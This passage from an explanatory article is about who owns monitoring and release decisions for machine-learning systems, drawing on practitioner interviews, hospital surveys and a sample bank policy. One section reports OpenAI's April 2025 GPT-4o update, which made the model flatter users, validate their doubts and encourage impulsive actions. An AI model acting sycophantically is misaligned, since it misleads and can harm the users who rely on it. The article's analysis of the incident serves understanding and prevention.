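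The owners also depend on one another. The owner of the live metric can't choose missed fraud as the metric unless the log links each fraud report to a prediction, so they need to talk to the log's owner before the release.

### What practitioners reported

For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, Nahar and Lewis (2021) interviewed 45 practitioners at 28 organisations about how data scientists and software engineers work together. They deliberately recruited most of the practitioners from outside the largest technology companies, which is also where most recent adopters of machine learning are.

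Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any telemetry, and most did no monitoring or online testing. Participants considered this work difficult and had no standard process for it. Projects often started without planning or assigning responsibility for it.

Participants from model teams at five organisations said they took no responsibility for the quality of the whole product, including tests in production, and that their work ended when they delivered an accurate model. At five other organisations, product teams had no plan for testing the complete system, or tested it only informally. Some established software companies left the testing to a quality-assurance team that had never tested a machine-learning product.

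Where telemetry existed, it belonged to the product team or the operations team, and the model team could not always see it. Four participants relied on the product team to tell them about problems. Others said that product and operations staff, who had access to the telemetry, often didn't know enough data science to give useful feedback.

Product teams rarely gave model teams any requirements beyond accuracy and data security, so most model teams didn't feel responsible for testing speed, memory use or fairness. Many also had trouble deciding when a model was accurate enough.

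Each team's bargaining power varied with whether the model or the product came first. Thirteen organisations built the model first, and where a separate product team joined later, it had little influence. Thirteen others added a model to an existing product, and their model teams often had to accept whatever data they were given. One participant could not get help from the company's data-warehouse team because the project's effect on profits was hard to measure. Telemetry has the same problem, since its benefit may not be visible until something breaks, while its cost is certain.

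Nahar and Lewis spoke to few managers and no clients, and to only one person at several organisations, so their figure of 11 in 28 is a poor estimate for the whole industry. The reasons people gave are still informative.

The 2023 summary of 50 practitioner studies by Nahar and colleagues shows that others reported similar difficulties:

| Difficulty | Studies reporting it |
|---|---|
| Teams consider monitoring and later changes only after launch | 15 |
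| Internal security and privacy policies restrict access to data | 10 |
| Testing and monitoring in production are hard and often not done | 5 |

Two of the studies also reported that people disagreed about who was responsible for what. These counts show how many studies mentioned a difficulty, not how many organisations had it. The summary isn't independent confirmation of the interviews at the 28 organisations, because those interviews are among its 50 studies.

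### What has changed since then

Recent studies suggest that tools have improved faster than the assignment of responsibility. Of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed in 2026, 30 reported gaps in organisation and skills, but only ten offered ways to address them. By contrast, nine sources reported difficulty in measuring drift, while 18 offered a method.

Most of the organisational help consisted of simpler dashboards, better documentation and general process guides. These let more people read a monitor but don't settle who acts on it. Naveed and colleagues list ownership across teams as an open problem, along with who sets monitoring requirements and who decides when to escalate a fault. They recommend that each monitor have someone responsible for it, someone who investigates its alerts and someone who can change its settings or approve a response. When an incident involves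 several parts of a system, the teams should also agree on who coordinates the investigation.

Two small Brazilian studies describe the problem from inside teams. Busquim, Villamizar and colleagues (2024), in *On the Interaction between Software Engineers and Data Scientists*, interviewed four members of a team building software to settle consumer disputes in Rio de Janeiro. The team's two data scientists and six software engineers worked in separate groups and held separate planning meetings. They got on well, but neither group always knew what the other was doing, and they found some errors late, when they connected the model to the rest of the system.

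Busquim and Lima (2024), in *Towards Effective Collaboration between Software Engineers and Data Scientists*, then asked five data scientists and two engineers to discuss possible remedies. Participants gave examples of how clear responsibilities and short, up-to-date documents could help. These are their opinions, and nobody measured whether the remedies worked.

Nobody seems to have repeated the count of organisations that collect telemetry. Most of the practitioners van der Maden and colleagues interviewed gathered user feedback, so collection may well be more common now. But the interviewees all worked on language-model products, so comparing the two samples can't establish a trend.

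### Why ownership is hard to settle

A good owner would understand the model, have access to the evidence, bear the consequences of mistakes and be accountable for them. At the bank, these roles are split among different people. The model team knows how to interpret a score or a confidence interval, and the operations team controls the log. Customer service answers the calls when B blocks legitimate payments, and the fraud department pays for the frauds that B misses. If the failure is serious, a senior manager has to explain it to the regulator.

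Separate budgets can lead competent teams to make bad decisions. Suppose a missed fraud costs a bank $200, and a wrongly blocked payment costs it $20 in staff time and lost business. A lower threshold would catch 50 more frauds a day but block 1,000 more honest payments, saving $10,000 a day in fraud and costing $20,000 a day in wrong blocks. A fraud department judged only on fraud losses would approve the change, as would a model team judged only on recall, even though the bank would lose $10,000 a day overall. Whoever sets the threshold should therefore have targets that include both costs.

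When the bank buys the model from a vendor, the vendor knows how it trained the model and when it last changed it, while the bank knows which payments turned out to be fraudulent. If recall falls, the vendor may suspect the bank's data and the bank may suspect the vendor's update, but neither has enough information to find the cause alone.

### Who checks purchased models in hospitals

The best evidence on purchased models comes from hospitals. About 65% of US hospitals in a 2023 American Hospital Association survey used predictive models, and 61% of those had evaluated them, according to MedTech Dive. The researchers who analysed the survey wrote that more hospitals needed to check their models for accuracy and bias on their own data.

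In the 2024 survey, 80% of the hospitals with predictive models used some from the supplier of their patient-records software. 74% named more than one group as accountable for evaluating the models. Two thirds named a special AI committee, 60% named department heads and 41% named IT staff. About 79% reported evaluating or monitoring at least some models after introducing them, and 18% did not know whether their hospital did.

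When several groups are accountable for a model, they may check it thoroughly, or each may assume that another is doing it. The survey doesn't show which is happening. A hospital could also count a single yearly check as monitoring.

#### The responsibility vacuum

Interviews are less reassuring than the survey. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts, including doctors, computer scientists and lawyers, for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*. Nearly all of the experts knew that models get worse over time, but the researchers found no well-funded, structured plan for maintaining models, even at large academic hospitals. A senior official at one such hospital said the hospital had monitored nothing five years earlier, so it began by checking each model once a year.

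Participants tended to pass responsibility for checking live models to someone else. A machine-learning researcher didn't think it was a researcher's role and suggested the hospital's IT team, but added that IT staff were too overwhelmed by old software. Others said that hospitals relied on doctors to catch the models' errors. A legal expert compared this to sending a whole football team off the field except the goalkeeper. Doctors and nurses see one patient at a time, so when they notice a model failing for one kind of patient, they may treat it as a one-off.

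Hospitals may also have reasons not to look for harm. Owens and colleagues argue that institutions sometimes benefit from "strategic ignorance", because courts do not always hold them liable for harm they didn't know about. Their interviews clearly show that people knew the risks and put speed first, but offer less evidence that anyone avoided measurement to escape blame.

One participant proposed copying the rules for hospital laboratories. In the United States, a certified laboratory must check a test locally before relying on it, even if the test is already approved, and must appoint a director who is responsible for this work. The director can delegate tasks but remains the single point of contact. This would suit purchased models well, because one person stays responsible no matter how many committees are involved.

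#### Hospitals and vendors

Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe. Ten were not yet monitoring any AI, mostly because their projects were still in early trials. The usual method was to compare the AI's results with radiologists' reports by hand.

Support from vendors varied. One radiologist said the vendor had offered no suggestions for monitoring and no way to send feedback. In other cases, the hospital's data rules kept the vendor from seeing the records it needed. Participants also had no agreed definition of an "AI adverse event", so they could not be sure what to report.

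Most participants thought the vendor and the hospital should share responsibility, and several gave the hospital the larger part because it has the duty of care. One said vendors shouldn't "mark their own homework". In *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, developers and health professionals also favoured shared responsibility, but patients mostly wanted to know who would help them if a prediction was wrong.

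The work also takes time that hospitals often don't provide. One radiologist in the study by Chow and colleagues did it voluntarily, without pay or recognition. If comparing one scan with its report takes three minutes, a hospital that checks 200 scans a month for each of ten models needs 100 hours a month, more than half of a full-time job. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* warns that hospitals which treat monitoring as ordinary IT overhead may not notice whether their staff have time for it.

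*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* proposes a clearer division of work. The vendor would supply technical documents and updates. The hospital would decide whether to use the model, name a clinical owner, set up an oversight group and keep its own record of which version is running. A new version, a new scanner or a change in the patient population would lead to another check. The proposed system is untested, but the hospital could use its version record to settle many disputes about whose change caused a fault.

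### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Unclear decision rules can cause trouble even at a company that runs every kind of test. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

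#### How the update passed its tests

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. During training, the model learns to produce answers that score well on a mixture of such signals. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

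Before release, the company used four kinds of check:

| Check | Result for this update | Could it block a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations of skills and behaviour | Generally good | No stated rule |
| Hands-on testing by staff experts | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off | No, it was advice |
| Safety evaluations, mainly of deliberate misuse | No problem reported | Yes |
| A/B test on a small share of users | Users seemed to like the model | No stated rule |

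None of the release evaluations measured sycophancy, although OpenAI discouraged it in its published principles for its models and its researchers were studying related problems. The expert testers did not mention it either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

OpenAI launched the update despite a vague doubt about it, because the numbers were good and the signals from users were positive. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

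The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because one of its measures, the rate of thumbs up and thumbs down, was the same kind of feedback the update had trained the model on. A model trained on approval will probably score well on approval, whether or not its answers are good for people. An independent measure, such as expert grades of emotional conversations, would have been a better check.

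#### The withdrawal

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they started returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid new faults.

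The response was fast once the problem was clear. But the release had gone from its first users to all users in about a day, which left little time for doubts to emerge while only a few people had it.

#### The new decision rules

OpenAI announced several changes to how it approves a release:

- Problems with behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, can now block a launch, as safety problems already could.
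- The company will block a launch on the basis of indirect measures or expert judgement even when the A/B results look good.
- Someone must explicitly approve the model's behaviour for each launch, weighing both the numbers and the testers' opinions.
- Hands-on tests count for more in the final decision.
- The release process includes tests for sycophancy.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give feedback.
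- OpenAI will announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

These rules address the main failure, because expert testers' doubts can now outweigh a good A/B result. However, OpenAI did not say who gives the approval or how strong a doubt must be to outweigh that result. Suppose ten of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and testers object to eight of those ten but also to 18 of the 90 good ones. Only eight of the 26 objections, or 31%, are correct. If every objection blocked an update permanently, the company would lose the 18 good updates. It makes more sense for an objection to pause the release while the team turns the doubt into a specific test. In April 2025, the team might have asked testers what felt wrong and then graded a few hundred emotional conversations.

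### Four ways to divide the decisions

The evidence for choosing between arrangements comes mostly from interviews and individual incidents, so any recommendation is partly a matter of judgement.

If the model team sets the rules, it can act quickly and understands the tests best. In a start-up where the same few people build the model and the product, this may be the only option. The drawback is that the team judges its own work. The interviews by Nahar and Lewis suggest that model teams also tend to focus on accuracy and may not see the telemetry.

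A product team is closer to the users and is usually hurt more by a bad release. It can also limit the harm in other ways, for example by texting a cardholder instead of blocking the payment. But it may misread statistical results or expect too much of the model. One participant in the same interviews had a project manager who wanted to claim that the model would produce no false positives. Product teams also have launch dates to meet, which can tempt them to lower the pass mark.

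A central group can apply the same standard to every team and has less stake in any one launch. If it runs a shared platform, it can also build logging and rollback once for everyone. Uber's safety score for models, for example, lets the company compare how thoroughly its teams test. But central groups can be slow and remote. If a review group meets every two weeks, a finished change waits a week on average, too long for a team that releases daily. Some British radiologists told Chow and colleagues that instructions from regional bodies might not suit the local hospital, while others wanted regional groups to lead because individual hospitals lacked the expertise.

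Under shared responsibility, written rules give each decision to whoever has the right knowledge and access. A computer scientist interviewed by Owens and colleagues recommended involving many kinds of people, partly because if the decision is wrong, "you can all share the blame together". Consulting widely is sensible, but when everyone shares the blame, no one may feel obliged to act. Written rules also become outdated when people leave or the product changes.

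Shared responsibility seems best for a company the size of the bank, as long as each decision has exactly one owner. A central group can set minimum standards and review the riskiest releases, while software applies the agreed limits to routine ones.

### A sample policy for the payment detector

The policy below covers every change to the model, the threshold or the code that prepares the inputs. Its numbers come from the earlier examples or are illustrative, and another bank would choose its own.

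| Decision | Owner | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | Head of the fraud product | Set it before the offline test. B's recall must beat A's by more than chance would explain. Precision may fall by at most one point, and recall in any chosen subgroup by at most three. |
| Live metric | Head of the fraud product | Fraud that gets through and is reported within 60 days decides the experiment. The bank must be able to rule out a rise of more than 0.02 percentage points in honest payments blocked. |
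| Contents of the log | Head of the model team | Record the inputs, score, decision and all version numbers. Keep every record for 90 days, then only blocked payments, reported frauds and 1% of the rest. |
| Access to the log | Privacy officer | The model team can read records with codes in place of names. An engineer who needs names to trace a fault can have them for seven days. |
| Traffic at risk | Head of risk | Start with 1% of payments for a day, then 5% for a day, then the A/B experiment. Letting through suspicious payments as a test needs separate written approval. |
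| Stopping a release | Engineer on call | Return all payments to A whenever B seems to be causing harm, without asking permission. Always do so if B blocks more than 50 of its first 10,000 payments. |
| Restarting a release | Head of the fraud product | Restart only after the model team has explained the fault in writing. |
| Answering alerts | Engineer on call | Respond to urgent alerts within 15 minutes and call the model team if the cause is unclear. |
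| Alert limits | Head of the model team | Review every limit each quarter, and record the reason for any change. |

Four general rules apply to all of these decisions:

1. Each owner names a deputy, and the bank publishes both names where all the teams can see them.
2. Any expert tester or customer-service manager can object to a release. The head of the fraud product must reply in writing before the release goes further, and the head of risk can delay it for up to two weeks for another test.
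3. If the bank buys the model, the vendor must announce each new version 14 days in advance, attach a version number to every score and keep the previous version available for 90 days. The bank's owners keep their roles.
4. The owners review the policy once a year and after every serious incident.

The policy makes it easier to stop a release than to restart one because stopping a good release by mistake does much less harm than leaving a faulty one running could do. With 1% of traffic, B catches about one more fraud a day than A, so if an engineer stops a good release, the bank misses roughly one extra fraud for each day of delay. If the engineer had to wait for a manager before stopping a faulty model, it could keep blocking honest customers in the meantime.

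The head of the fraud product owns three of the decisions, so this person's targets must include both fraud losses and wrongly blocked payments. Otherwise the policy would repeat the mistake in the threshold example. The head of risk has control of the traffic so that someone without a launch date to meet can limit the harm.

The bank can check whether people know the policy by separately asking an engineer, a product manager and a customer service employee, "Who can stop model B tonight?" If their answers differ, the bank should resolve the disagreement before the next release.
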